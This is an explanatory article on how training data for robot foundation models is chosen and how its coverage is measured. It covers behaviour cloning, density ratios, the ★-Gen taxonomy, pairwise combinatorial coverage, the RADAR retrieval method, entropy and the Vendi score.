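# Choosing training data for robot foundation models: how data coverage is measured and what its gaps do

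## How robots learn from recorded behaviour, and what data coverage means

A robot foundation model is a neural network that controls a robot after training on a large, varied set of recordings, so that one model can serve many tasks, places or robot bodies. The older practice was to train a separate model for each robot, task and setting. The recordings include people controlling robots remotely, people doing tasks by hand, and robots in simulation. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works that take the newer approach, the earliest from December 2022. It also reviews evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

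The abilities of such a model depend heavily on what its recordings contain. Anyone paying for the recordings will want to know which data produces which abilities, and what the robot does in situations the data doesn't cover.

### What a policy takes in and puts out

Roboticists call the trained model a policy. At each decision it receives images from one or more cameras, usually an instruction in words, and readings of the robot's own joints. It returns a short run of future movements, an "action chunk". Kadam and Parsa write this as

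$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

where $I_t$ stands for the images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the joint readings and $A_t$ for the next $H$ actions. If the builders start from a model pretrained on images and text, the result is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Most VLAs act on the current moment alone and keep no record of earlier frames.

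One example is the set of policies in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which control a station with two arms. Each policy takes three images of 224 by 224 pixels, one from a camera above the table and one from each gripper, along with 14 numbers for the state of the arms and the text of the task. It outputs a chunk of 30 successive sets of target joint positions. The robot executes 30 sets a second, so each chunk covers one second of movement.

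### What one demonstration contains

A demonstration is one recording of a task being done. The most common way to make one is teleoperation, in which a person moves a set of controls and the robot follows, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements.

XDOF's *ABC-130k*, the same project's dataset description, lists what one recording contains: joint positions and actions for each arm, the opening of each gripper on a scale from 0 to 1, a video stream from each camera, the camera calibration and the task name. About a third of the recordings also have labels for the steps within the task. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset from a single-armed robot, also includes depth images, who controlled the robot, and whether the attempt succeeded.

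A recording of robot behaviour pairs what the sensors registered at each instant with what the robot then did, and each pair can serve as a training example. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) reports 200 ordinary demonstrations of about a minute and a half each, recorded at 30 frames a second. The team changed the arrangement of toilet, table and sponge once per demonstration, so the roughly 540,000 frames cover only 200 arrangements. Counting frames or hours therefore makes a dataset seem more varied than it is.

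### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning means training a policy to reproduce the recorded actions, given the recorded observations. The computer draws a moment from a recording and feeds the observation to the policy, which outputs an action chunk. The computer then measures how far this chunk lies from what the operator made the robot do, and shifts the policy's parameters slightly so as to reduce the difference. Over $N$ recorded moments the aim is

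$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i), A_i\big)$$

with $\theta$ for the parameters and $\ell$ for the measure of difference. Allshire and colleagues made 200,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 4,608 examples.

This formula averages over the data, so a situation that is rare in the recordings has little weight in training, however common it is in use. It also measures only how closely the policy matches the operator's movements, not whether the plate ends up in the rack. A policy can therefore have a low loss and still do badly at the task. When Allshire and colleagues compared checkpoints of their policies, the training loss computed on held-out recordings had no significant correlation with success on the real robot. The plain distance between predicted and recorded actions did correlate with success, but the team found that such measures could not reliably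 predict success rates or reveal how a policy fails.

### Pretraining and post-training

Builders usually train in stages. Pretraining uses broad data from many tasks, and often from many robots. Post-training continues training that model on a smaller dataset for the target robot and task. Both stages may use the same training method. Kadam and Parsa describe plain supervised training on recordings from the target robot as the default for post-training.

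Allshire and colleagues tested what the broad pretraining stage contributes on four fiddly tasks: pulling a credit card out of a wallet, sorting LEGO bricks, fitting a pen cap and unscrewing a bottle cap. For each task they trained three policies that differed only in their starting point. One started from scratch, one from a model pretrained on the 3,500 hours of public data, and one from a model pretrained on 7,000 hours of internal data. On every task, the policies with more pretraining did better. The comparison does not separate the effect of more hours from that of more variety, and the researchers attribute the gain to more data in one part of the paper and to more diverse data in another.

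The stages can differ enormously in size. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes EgoScale, a training scheme for robot hands that starts with 20,854 hours of video of people at work. It then uses about 50 hours of human recordings matched to the robot's cameras and joints, together with about 4 hours from the robot, and ends with post-training on the task. Nvidia reported an even larger gap for its GR00T 2 model in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026), average success over 50 tasks that the robot had not practised rose from 40% with no demonstrations to 71% with one per task and 95% with five, which amounted to less than three minutes of robot data. But Nvidia had picked those 50 from tasks that already passed 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% partly reflects that selection. The figures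 show that a few demonstrations can be enough for some tasks, but not how often a new task will be one of them.

### Why there is no web text for robots

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Construction Physics cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text, a thousand times what the language model GPT-3 trained on in 2020. Nothing comparable exists for robots. The web has many videos of people loading dishwashers, but they do not include joint positions or motor commands. Khazatsky and colleagues point out that data with both observations and actions is hard to scrape from the internet, so somebody has to take a robot to a place and operate it. In their own project, 50 data collectors produced 350 hours of successful demonstrations over 12 months, about seven hours per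 person.

Open collections have still grown. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled existing datasets from 21 institutions. Karl Pertsch, one of its organisers, told Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest robot datasets in research had previously held a few tens of hours. Most of the pooled recordings came from controlled laboratories, and DROID was an attempt to move beyond them into offices and homes. Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K in June 2026. In September 2026 Understanding AI still called it the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, at 3,500 hours. *FineART* (2026), a later release for two-armed robots, is about half that size.

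| Dataset | Hours | Demonstrations | Range | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | about 2,000 | over 1 million | 22 robot bodies | Davison; Kadam and Parsa |
| DROID (2024) | 350 | 76,000 | 86 tasks, 564 scenes, one type of arm | Khazatsky and colleagues |
| ABC-130K (June 2026) | 3,553 | 134,806 | 195 tasks, one two-armed station | Allshire and colleagues |
| FineART (September 2026) | 1,718 | 40,543 | 151 tasks, one two-armed station | *FineART* |

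XDOF gives 3,590.7 hours and 130,703 recordings for ABC-130K, which differs slightly from the paper's figures. The description "largest" holds only for data from remotely controlled robots. *RxBrain* (2026) uses an open dataset called RealOmni-Open, with over 13,000 hours that people recorded with handheld, sensor-equipped grippers and without a robot, and Nvidia has published 100,000 hours of human video. *MM-ABC* (2026) combined 12 datasets but had only 5,166 hours after cleaning. Some companies hold 100,000 hours or more of their own data.

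### Two definitions of coverage

With data this scarce, the content of the recorded hours matters a good deal. Coverage is how well the training data represents the target distribution, meaning the situations the robot is meant to work in and how often each occurs. Coverage can be defined precisely in two ways, and the same dataset can have good coverage under one and poor coverage under the other.

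Support asks whether any training example matches a given situation at all. No two camera images are identical, so a match needs a measure of distance $d$ and a tolerance $\tau$. A situation $x$ has support if some training example $x_i$ satisfies

$$d(x, x_i) \le \tau$$

Measured coverage depends heavily on the tolerance chosen for counting two scenes as a match. A blue mug may have no match in a dataset full of white ones if the tolerance is strict, whereas any mug on any table matches any other if it is loose.

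The density ratio compares frequencies:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}$$

The ratio is a situation's share of use divided by its share of the training data. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal, and a higher ratio means the data under-represents the situation. As the situation's share of the data approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and at zero the situation is outside the data's support.

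In a hypothetical example, a robot throws bottles into a bin. Crushed bottles make up 10% of the bottles it encounters in use but 0.1% of those in its training data, so the density ratio is 0.10 / 0.001 = 100. A dataset of 10,000 demonstrations would include ten with crushed bottles, compared with 1,000 if it matched the proportions in use. Crushed bottles pass the support test because they appear in the data, but the density ratio shows that they are underrepresented by a factor of 100.

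Suppose the policy fails on half of the crushed bottles and on 5% of the others. A test set drawn in the same proportions as the training data gives a failure rate of 0.1% × 50% + 99.9% × 5%, or about 5.0%. In use the rate is 10% × 50% + 90% × 5% = 9.5%, nearly double, and crushed bottles cause more than half of the failures. In general, with $e(x)$ for the failure rate in situation $x$,

$$\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\, e(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\, w(x)\, e(x)$$

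so anyone who knows the ratios can correct a misleading test result by weighting it. The correction works only where the data has support. If there are no crushed bottles in the test set, no weight will bring them in.

A high ratio doesn't prove there is a problem, because the absolute number of examples also matters. A situation that makes up 0.1% of a million demonstrations still has a thousand examples, which may be plenty. One that makes up 10% of a set of 50 has only five, even if its ratio is exactly 1. A ratio of 1 isn't always the goal either, since a hard situation may need more than its share of the data and an easy one less.

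A policy trained by behaviour cloning outputs an action chunk for any input. When the training data doesn't cover an input, the policy still moves the arms, but the training objective doesn't constrain how it moves them.

### Coverage, diversity and volume

Volume is the number of hours or demonstrations in a dataset, and diversity is how varied the dataset is. Coverage differs from both because it is defined relative to a target.

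A large dataset is not necessarily diverse, as a comparison by Khazatsky and colleagues shows. MT-Opt, which robots gathered largely on their own, has 800,000 trajectories from a single scene, while DROID has less than a tenth as many from 564 scenes. Diversity appears to matter more than volume for performance in unfamiliar places. Kadam and Parsa cite the experiments behind RT-1, an early robot model from 2022, in which diversity mattered more. Construction Physics likewise notes that recordings from robots already at work are extremely repetitive, which makes them much less useful for training.

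A diverse dataset can still have no examples of the task a robot needs to do. Every DROID recording shows only one arm, so the dataset has no examples of handing a plate from one gripper to the other, however many kitchens it includes. A narrow dataset can be enough if the robot will only ever do one job at one bench.

Papers often use "coverage" loosely. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) uses "scene coverage" to report that its 32,518 real-robot trajectories span four household settings, with about 3,400 of them at the laundry basket. These figures are counts, and measuring coverage requires comparing them with an intended use. If a robot will spend half its time at the laundry basket, which makes up about 10% of the data, that setting's share of use is roughly 5 times its share of the data. If the robot will work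 in the kitchen, none of the four settings matches.

### What the robot sees, what it must do, and the states it gets into

A situation can match the training data in some ways but not others, so a claim of coverage has to specify which ones. The match can be in what the robot sees, such as rooms, lighting, objects and camera angles, or in what it must do, which includes the task and its movements, down to where within the arm's reach they take place. Some recordings can cover what the robot sees while others cover what it must do. For example, Pertsch told Davison about a robot that picked up a Coke can although its own data contained none. Its training had also included recordings from other robots, some of them with Coke cans.

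The states the robot reaches while working are harder to cover because its own actions produce them. A skilled operator seldom drops the plate or grips it by the wrong edge, and so seldom records how to recover. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how a small initial error takes the policy into states the expert rarely demonstrated, where further errors are more likely and can accumulate.

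Allshire and colleagues found that their pretrained policy could not fold a cardboard box at all. After they trained it on ten more hours of box folding, recorded under a stricter procedure, it still scored only 24%. They judged that the policy had learned the general course of the task but failed at the small adjustments along the way. If so, the data covered the box and the folds but lacked the skewed, half-folded boxes that the policy kept producing.

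For states that a robot reaches through its own errors, the numerator of the density ratio is how often a particular policy visits them, which depends on the policy rather than on the home or factory. A policy that makes different errors will visit different states. Even a thorough list of rooms, objects and tasks will not include these states, so finding them requires running the robot and observing where it goes wrong.

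## Describing the target capability and comparing it with the training data

A goal such as "load the dishwasher in any home" is too vague to check a dataset against, because it doesn't specify which dishes, which kitchens or which failures the owner would tolerate. Whoever chooses the data has to list the tasks, the factors that can vary during them, how often each value of a factor occurs, and the mistakes that would cause harm.

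### From a wish to a list

The running example is a two-armed robot that clears a table and loads a dishwasher in homes it has never seen. All figures for it are illustrative. The job contains at least five tasks: picking up a dish, opening the dishwasher, pulling out the rack, placing the dish and closing everything again. Each task needs its own line in the capability description, because a thousand recordings of picking up plates do not show how a rack slides.

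A factor is one aspect of a situation that can vary, such as the lighting or the height of the table. Some factors, like the type of dish, have natural values. Others, like table height, are continuous, and someone has to divide them into ranges. The boundaries are partly arbitrary, so tables 74 and 75 cm high may fall into different ranges while tables 75 and 79 cm high fall into the same one.

Developers can estimate the share of use for each value from photographs of a sample of kitchens or from a pilot robot's logs. Even rough estimates help, because calculating a density ratio requires these shares.

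Frequency is a poor guide to harm. A plate in the wrong slot means a second wash, but a glass dropped on a tiled floor leaves splinters where someone may walk barefoot, and a robot that swings round with a knife can cut the person next to it. If sharp knives are 2% of the load, a team that collects data in proportion to use will record very little with them. Each dangerous mistake therefore needs its own entry in the list, with the values that make it possible. The finished list can also serve as the stated operating conditions that limit where the robot may run.

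### The ★-Gen taxonomy

A new tablecloth and a lower table are both changes to the scene, but only the lower table requires the arms to move differently. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such changes by their effect on what a policy receives and what it should do. Their scheme, ★-Gen, starts from a base task $\tau$ and compares it with a changed version $\tau'$:

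- The change is visual if the initial images differ, $p_\tau(o_0) \neq p_{\tau'}(o_0)$. Example: the plate is orange instead of white.
- It is semantic if the instruction differs, $\ell_\tau \neq \ell_{\tau'}$. Example: "put carrot on plate" becomes "put the orange object on the plate".
- It is behavioural if an expert would now act differently. Example: the carrot is heavier and needs a firmer grip.

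A change can be of more than one kind, which gives seven possible combinations. Lowering the table changes both the image and the movement. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini changes the image, the instruction and the grasp. A purely behavioural change, such as extra weight or a slippery surface, can't be visible in the first image, because it would then be visual too.

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues define 22 narrower axes within the seven categories, such as object poses or camera viewpoint, and individual factors within each axis. They consider the seven categories complete for a policy that works from images and instructions, but concede that the axes are subjective and that others could group them differently. The scheme covers only short tasks and one change at a time, so a list for table clearing has to add the order of the steps.

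The team used the scheme to test three open VLAs on a real robot. They trained the models on the open dataset Bridge V2, with 10 or 50 added demonstrations of each of four base tasks. They then changed one thing at a time and ran five trials per condition. Across the four tasks, one of the models, OpenVLA, succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with nothing changed, 11 with extra objects in view, 13 with a lower table, 4 with objects of another size or shape, and none with the camera moved. With so few trials, differences of two or three mean little. But the policy failed every trial with the camera moved, even though that change requires no new arm movement, so the kind of change does not determine how hard it is for the policy.

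All the models generally handled purely visual changes, other than changes of viewpoint, better than behavioural ones, and they did poorly on most semantic changes even though each was built on a language model. Models that scored well on one visual axis tended to score well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.84, but scores on different semantic axes were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). A policy that can follow a rephrased instruction may still fail to understand "the object in the sink", so a list should give each type of instruction its own line. *RoboPlayground* (2026), which labels its test tasks in the same three ways, also found that six policies trained on identical demonstrations handled some kinds of change clearly better than others.

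### Eight factors, 65,536 combinations and 448 pairs

For the table-clearing robot, a list of eight factors with four values each might look like this. The shares are invented.

| Factor | Values and share of use | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Object | plate 35%, bowl or mug 30%, clear glass 20%, cutlery 15% | visual and behavioural |
| Position | easy reach 50%, table edge 20%, far side 20%, in a stack 10% | visual and behavioural |
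| Table height | under 70 cm 10%, 70–74 cm 30%, 75–79 cm 50%, 80 cm or more 10% | visual and behavioural |
| Rack | empty 30%, quarter full 30%, half full 25%, nearly full 15% | visual and behavioural |
| Lighting | daylight 40%, ceiling light 40%, direct sun 10%, dim 10% | visual |
| Table surface | wood 45%, white 25%, patterned cloth 20%, dark gloss 10% | visual |
| Clutter | none 20%, out of the way 50%, on the dishes 15%, in the way 15% | visual, and behavioural if the arms must deal with it |
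| Instruction | "clear the table" 50%, "load the dishwasher" 30%, "put the dishes away" 15%, "leave the glasses" 5% | semantic, and behavioural for "leave the glasses" |

Eight factors with four values each give $4^8 = 65{,}536$ combinations, and a ninth would multiply that by four. The toilet-cleaning team mentioned earlier recorded 200 arrangements. No dataset will contain every combination of even this short list of factors, so the comparison between the target capability and the training data must use a smaller unit than the full combination.

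Software testers have the same difficulty with programs that take many settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes their usual solution, pairwise testing, in which every pair of values of different settings appears together in at least one test. The method relies on the observation that most software faults depend on one or two conditions, as when a faulty line of code runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. In one example, an application must run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, protocol, processor and database, and ten tests cover all the pairs.

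In the running example there are $\binom{8}{2} = 28$ pairs of factors, each with $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of values, or 448 in all. If one recording shows one dish going from table to rack, it has one value of each factor and covers 28 pairs at once. Covering all 448 takes more than 16 recordings, but a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. (Choosing which combinations to record has further rules, because factors that always occur together can mislead a policy.)

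Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply the same count to training data. Write $D^t$ for the combinations of $t$ values that occur in a dataset $D$, and $\mathcal{U}^t$ for all those that are possible. The coverage of the dataset, and the gap between a target set $T$ and a training set $S$, are

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}, \qquad SDCC^t(T, S) = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

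The second formula gives the share of the target's combinations that are missing from the training data. If the team never records at a table of 80 cm or more, the data lacks all pairs of that value with the four values of each of the seven other factors, 28 pairs in all. Coverage is 420 / 448, or about 94%, and the gap is about 6%.

### What pairwise coverage misses

The count of covered pairs ignores how often each pair occurs. If the factors vary independently, plates under a ceiling light make up 14% of use and cutlery in dim light 1.5%, yet each counts as one pair out of 448. Adding up the covered pairs' shares of use corrects for this if the shares are right. Independence is often a bad assumption in a kitchen, where breakfast bowls and low morning sun tend to occur together.

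Pairwise coverage also ignores anything that depends on three or more factors. A dataset may include glasses in direct sun, glasses on dark gloss and dark gloss in direct sun, but never a glass on a dark glossy table in the sun, where reflections could hide its rim. The eight factors have 3,584 such triples. NIST found that 67% of failures in a NASA distributed database depended on a single value, 93% on at most two and 98% on at most three. For a web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report lower shares of about 40%, about 70% and almost 90%. NIST warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance matters. Testing every triple is still practical in software. For ten factors with four values each, 151 tests cover all triples,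 whereas random selection needs over 900.

These percentages come from programs that people wrote, and it is unclear how far they apply to a trained policy. Faulty code tends to fail whenever the conditions that trigger the fault are present, while a trained model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Testing a combination once may therefore not be enough, as Cody and colleagues note. Likewise, one training recording of a glass in direct sun counts as covering that pair, but it may not teach the policy to find the rim.

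Some direct evidence that the count predicts errors comes from images of handwritten digits, not from robots. Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits, then tested it on 10,000 digits at each of several angles. They described each image by four factors. At 30 degrees, the classifier recognised 76% of the images whose pairs of factor values all occurred in the training data, and 51% of those with at least one missing pair. At 45 degrees, it recognised 49% and 18%. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) also cites a finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model.

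In early trials of the digit experiment, however, the researchers omitted the one factor that changes when a digit turns and found no link between coverage and error. A list of factors that omits the one that matters can therefore look complete while the policy fails. The gap as defined above, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were absent from training, also stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90. The correlation reported in the paper uses the opposite gap, which counts training pairs that were absent from the test images. Pairwise coverage identified the harder images at a given angle, but one overall percentage would not have predicted the drop in accuracy.

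### Why "unseen" is a weak claim

Developers often report that a robot succeeded in an "unseen" home, but in one sense most homes are unseen. A dataset of 10,000 recordings can contain at most 15% of the 65,536 combinations above, so a combination picked at random is unseen at least 85% of the time, however ordinary it is. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, point out that a kitchen with a different layout demands far more of a policy than one with a different countertop colour, though both are "unseen". The word also doesn't specify which data the kitchen was missing from. It may be new to the small post-training set but common in the pretraining data, which is private for many models.

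Benchmark scores can also combine the effects of several kinds of variation. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests robot policies in simulation and the real world. In its generalisation tasks, half the episodes are standard and half are "random", with changes to backgrounds, clutter, lighting and the objects themselves. The difference in score measures robustness to all these changes together, so a buyer cannot use it to decide whether to pay for data with more varied lighting or more varied objects.

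*SC3-Eval* (2026) uses a much more precise test. Its policies learned to clear a table by putting certain objects in certain places. For the out-of-distribution version, the researchers kept the workspace, the objects and the form of the instruction, and changed only which object goes where. They describe this as new task semantics without new pixels or motions. By the ★-Gen definition it is also a behavioural change, because the right action for the same starting image is now different. Readers can disagree about the label, but they know exactly what changed. A claim about the dishwasher robot should be as specific, identifying the dataset, the factors that took values absent from it, and the familiar values that appeared together for the first time.

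### Comparing a task with the data: RADAR

People can make this comparison by hand for a few hundred recordings, but not for a million, few of which will have labels for table height or clutter. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues built RADAR to make the comparison from the recordings themselves. It compares the first image and instruction of a new task with those of the demonstrations in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

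The definitions rest on two kinds of match. A demonstration $d$ is a visual match, $V(d)$, if its first image could have come from the new task, give or take small differences in position or light. It is a behavioural match, $B(d)$, if its recorded actions would be the right ones for the new task. The task is then

- in-distribution if some $d \in \mathcal{D}$ satisfies both $V(d)$ and $B(d)$;
- visual generalisation if no $d$ satisfies both, but some $d$ satisfies $B(d)$;
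- behavioural generalisation if no $d$ satisfies $B(d)$.

Both matches must come from the same demonstration. If one demonstration shows the right table and another shows the right movement, the task still requires visual generalisation. The definitions require only that a match exists, so one in a million demonstrations is enough. They exclude changes to the instruction alone, which the researchers consider an easier problem.

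RADAR applies the definitions in three steps:

1. Retrieve. A robot policy turns the first image and instruction of every demonstration into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar inputs lie close together. It does the same for the new task, and the program keeps the nearest demonstrations, 20 in the main experiments and 50 for large datasets.
2. Compare. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images and text, looks at the new task beside each retrieved demonstration. It describes how they differ on seven ★-Gen axes, three visual and four behavioural, and decides for each axis whether they match.
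3. Label. A demonstration that differs on any behavioural axis counts as behavioural, one that differs only on visual axes as visual, and one that differs on none as in-distribution. The closest relationship found among the retrieved demonstrations becomes the label for the task.

Suppose the new task is to pick up a clear glass from a dark glossy table. If 19 of the 20 retrieved recordings show the glass in a different position, and one shows it in the same position but on a wooden table, the task is labelled visual generalisation.

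The choice of embedding matters because the search has to rank a familiar movement in a strange setting above a strange movement in a familiar setting. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues checked this with edited images of a knife that a robot had to put on a plate. Replacing the knife with a fork or spoon in the same position changed the embedding by 0.021 and 0.064 respectively, while shifting the knife changed it by 0.145. The ordering failed only when the scene's appearance changed drastically, as an image with many edits, including a granite counter, was further from the original than one in which the knife had moved.

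### How well RADAR works

The team ran a controlled test on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, using three families of tasks: putting an object on a plate, unzipping a lunch bag and folding a dress. They varied the objects, positions, surroundings and brightness to make 2,328 labelled variations. For each held-out task, they assembled datasets that contained an exact match, only a behavioural match, or neither, so they knew in advance how well each dataset matched the task.

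Retrieval using embeddings from robot policies recovered 80–90% of the relevant demonstrations from the nearest 5–10% of the data. Over 96% of the sets of 20 retrieved demonstrations contained at least one relevant demonstration, which is enough for a correct label. Models trained on images and text but not on robot data were much worse at finding the right movement in a changed scene.

Results for the comparison step were less even. The shares of correct labels below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro as the vision-language model. Guessing would give about 33%.

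| Task family | In-distribution cases | Visual cases | Behavioural cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on plate | 94.9% | 82.7% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Lunch bag | 93.8% | 71.4% | 54.0% | 72.8% |
| Dress | 98.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55.2% |

The model had trouble with small differences, such as a lunch bag turned slightly or a dress one size larger. A dinner plate two centimetres wider than any in the data would be a similar difference, and it can affect whether the plate fits the rack. Stronger models did better on the first two families, but on the dress the smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.3%, higher than 3.1 Pro.

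RADAR's errors are a problem for anyone looking for gaps mainly because many of them hide missing movements. Of 48 dress tasks that needed a movement absent from the data, RADAR labelled 16 as in-distribution and another 16 as differing only visually. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues suspect the labelling rule, under which one false match among the retrieved demonstrations is enough to hide a missing movement. If the model wrongly declared a match in 5% of comparisons, independently, the chance of at least one false match in 20 would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. When the team required two matches, accuracy rose to 71.0% on the dress but fell to 84.7% on the plate. A user can also have the program withhold a label that rests on one demonstration and pass the case to a person, which happened in 12–28% of cases.

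The researchers then ran RADAR on two large datasets. For 35 test tasks from the earlier ★-Gen study, RADAR's labels matched the human labels 77.1% of the time. The search through Bridge V2 found similar scenes and objects but no demonstration with the exact movement a test task needed. Every in-distribution or visual label therefore came from the few demonstrations the ★-Gen team had added for the base tasks.

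The second dataset had over a million ALOHA 2 demonstrations but no correct labels to score against, so the evidence from it is a set of examples. RADAR often agreed with how people had classified the test tasks. However, some scenes that people had called in-distribution had someone standing in the background, and RADAR labelled these as visual generalisation. The eight factors of the running example also leave out people in the room, so a team could cover all 448 pairs without noticing the omission.

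### What the first image leaves out

RADAR assumes that every relevant difference is visible at the start, which is false for the dishwasher robot. The dishwasher is shut when the robot first looks at the table, so the image doesn't show how full the rack is, and that determines where the dish can go. Splitting the job into its tasks and comparing the first image of each would make the rack visible. It wouldn't help with a mug that turns out to be full, or with greasy cutlery, because images don't show weight or friction.

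Gao, Sadigh and colleagues give precise insertion as another case, where two attempts look identical until the parts touch. They expect such cases to become harder to tell apart as datasets grow and the nearest demonstrations look more alike. Sliding a plate between two others in a crowded rack is one such task.

The comparison leaves out the states that a policy reaches through its own errors. An in-distribution label means that the training data includes a correct demonstration of the task from a similar starting state. If the robot lets go of a glass too early and the glass wedges sideways between two plates, the label does not indicate whether any recording shows how to free it.

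## Measuring how much variety a dataset contains

RADAR labels one task at a time, but a team choosing between two datasets or deciding where to record next also needs measures of a whole dataset. Researchers have proposed several. Three of them have "entropy" in their names, but they can rank the same datasets differently because each uses different information from the recordings.

### Distance to the nearest training example

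RADAR's retrieval step ranks demonstrations by their distance from a new case. The smallest of those distances is already a measure:

$$d_{\min}(x) = \min_i d(x, x_i)$$

This is the quantity used in the support test, without the tolerance. Calculating it requires cases $x$ from the intended use, so it measures coverage, whereas the other measures in this section describe a dataset on its own.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured the distance between held-out and training examples for a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. He used the front camera to find the ball's position in each of 225 demonstrations, held out 25, and trained four kinds of policy on sets of 12 to 200 of the rest. The median distance from a held-out ball to the nearest training ball was 19 mm with 12 demonstrations, 12 mm with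 50 and 5 mm with 200. Success rose as this distance fell. ACT, a policy trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100.

Both figures depend on the number of demonstrations, so their improving together proves little. A fairer test holds that number fixed and compares the ten positions at which Cowling tested the robot. The robot did slightly worse at positions farther from a training ball, but the average rank correlation of −0.26 could be chance (p = 0.08). The link was clearest with 12 demonstrations (−0.53) and absent with 200 (+0.15), when every test position had a training ball within 11 mm. Distance may matter while the gaps are large and stop mattering once they shrink to a few millimetres, but ten positions are too few to show this. One of the two hardest positions, for instance, was far from the training balls and also partly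 out of the camera's view.

The distance reflects only the quantities chosen for it, so a distance based on ball positions doesn't account for lighting. Cowling tested the robot in a dimmer room than the one in the recordings, and one of his policies moved the arm at all in only 2 of 50 rollouts there, compared with 16 of 50 in brighter light.

Even a measure based only on position requires choosing a frame of reference. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) measures the gripper's distance from the training trajectories in the frame of the target object. A gripper 5 cm above a plate therefore matches recordings with the gripper at that height above a plate, wherever the plate is. But the measure leaves out the gripper's orientation. *FreeSpeed* (2026) compares the features that the policy computes from its observations, averaging the distance to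 the five nearest training examples. Because this distance has no natural unit, *FreeSpeed* also calculates it for each training example against the others to show how large an ordinary distance is.

### Counts and entropy

Dataset descriptions usually give the number of distinct task, scene or object labels. These crude counts can still help predict performance. Cowling cites work by Lin and colleagues, who found that success in new environments and with new objects depends far more on the number of environments and objects in the training data than on the number of demonstrations. But a count doesn't show how the recordings are divided among the scenes. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, add that it doesn't account for redundant recordings or the different paths a robot can take through the same task in the same scene.

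Entropy takes the division into account. If a share $p_i$ of the recordings comes from kitchen $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of kitchens, meaning the number of equally represented kitchens that would have the same entropy. Suppose the recordings for the table-clearing robot come from four kitchens in shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% (illustrative figures). Then

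$$H = 0.7 \times 0.515 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 1.36 \text{ bits}, \qquad 2^{1.36} \approx 2.6$$

so the dataset has about 2.6 effective kitchens. An even split would have 2 bits, or 4 effective kitchens.

The measure can mislead when a dataset grows. A team with ten recordings from each of four kitchens has 4 effective kitchens. If it records 60 more in the first kitchen, the shares become 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the figure drops to 2.6, although the team still has all its earlier recordings. The drop reflects a real change, since behaviour cloning averages over the data and the first kitchen now has 70% of the weight, but it doesn't show that the dataset has become worse.

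Entropy also needs labels, and it treats any two labels as equally different. Two flats by the same builder, with different tiles, add as much as a flat and a farmhouse. (In a pooled collection, variety within each sub-dataset and variety between them can also differ, which matters for misleading correlations.)

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng removed the need for labels in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The input is a number for each pair of recordings that expresses how similar they are, usually from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. These numbers form a matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares:

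$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all $n$ recordings are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. For two recordings with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4, meaning the pair is as varied as about 1.4 completely distinct recordings.

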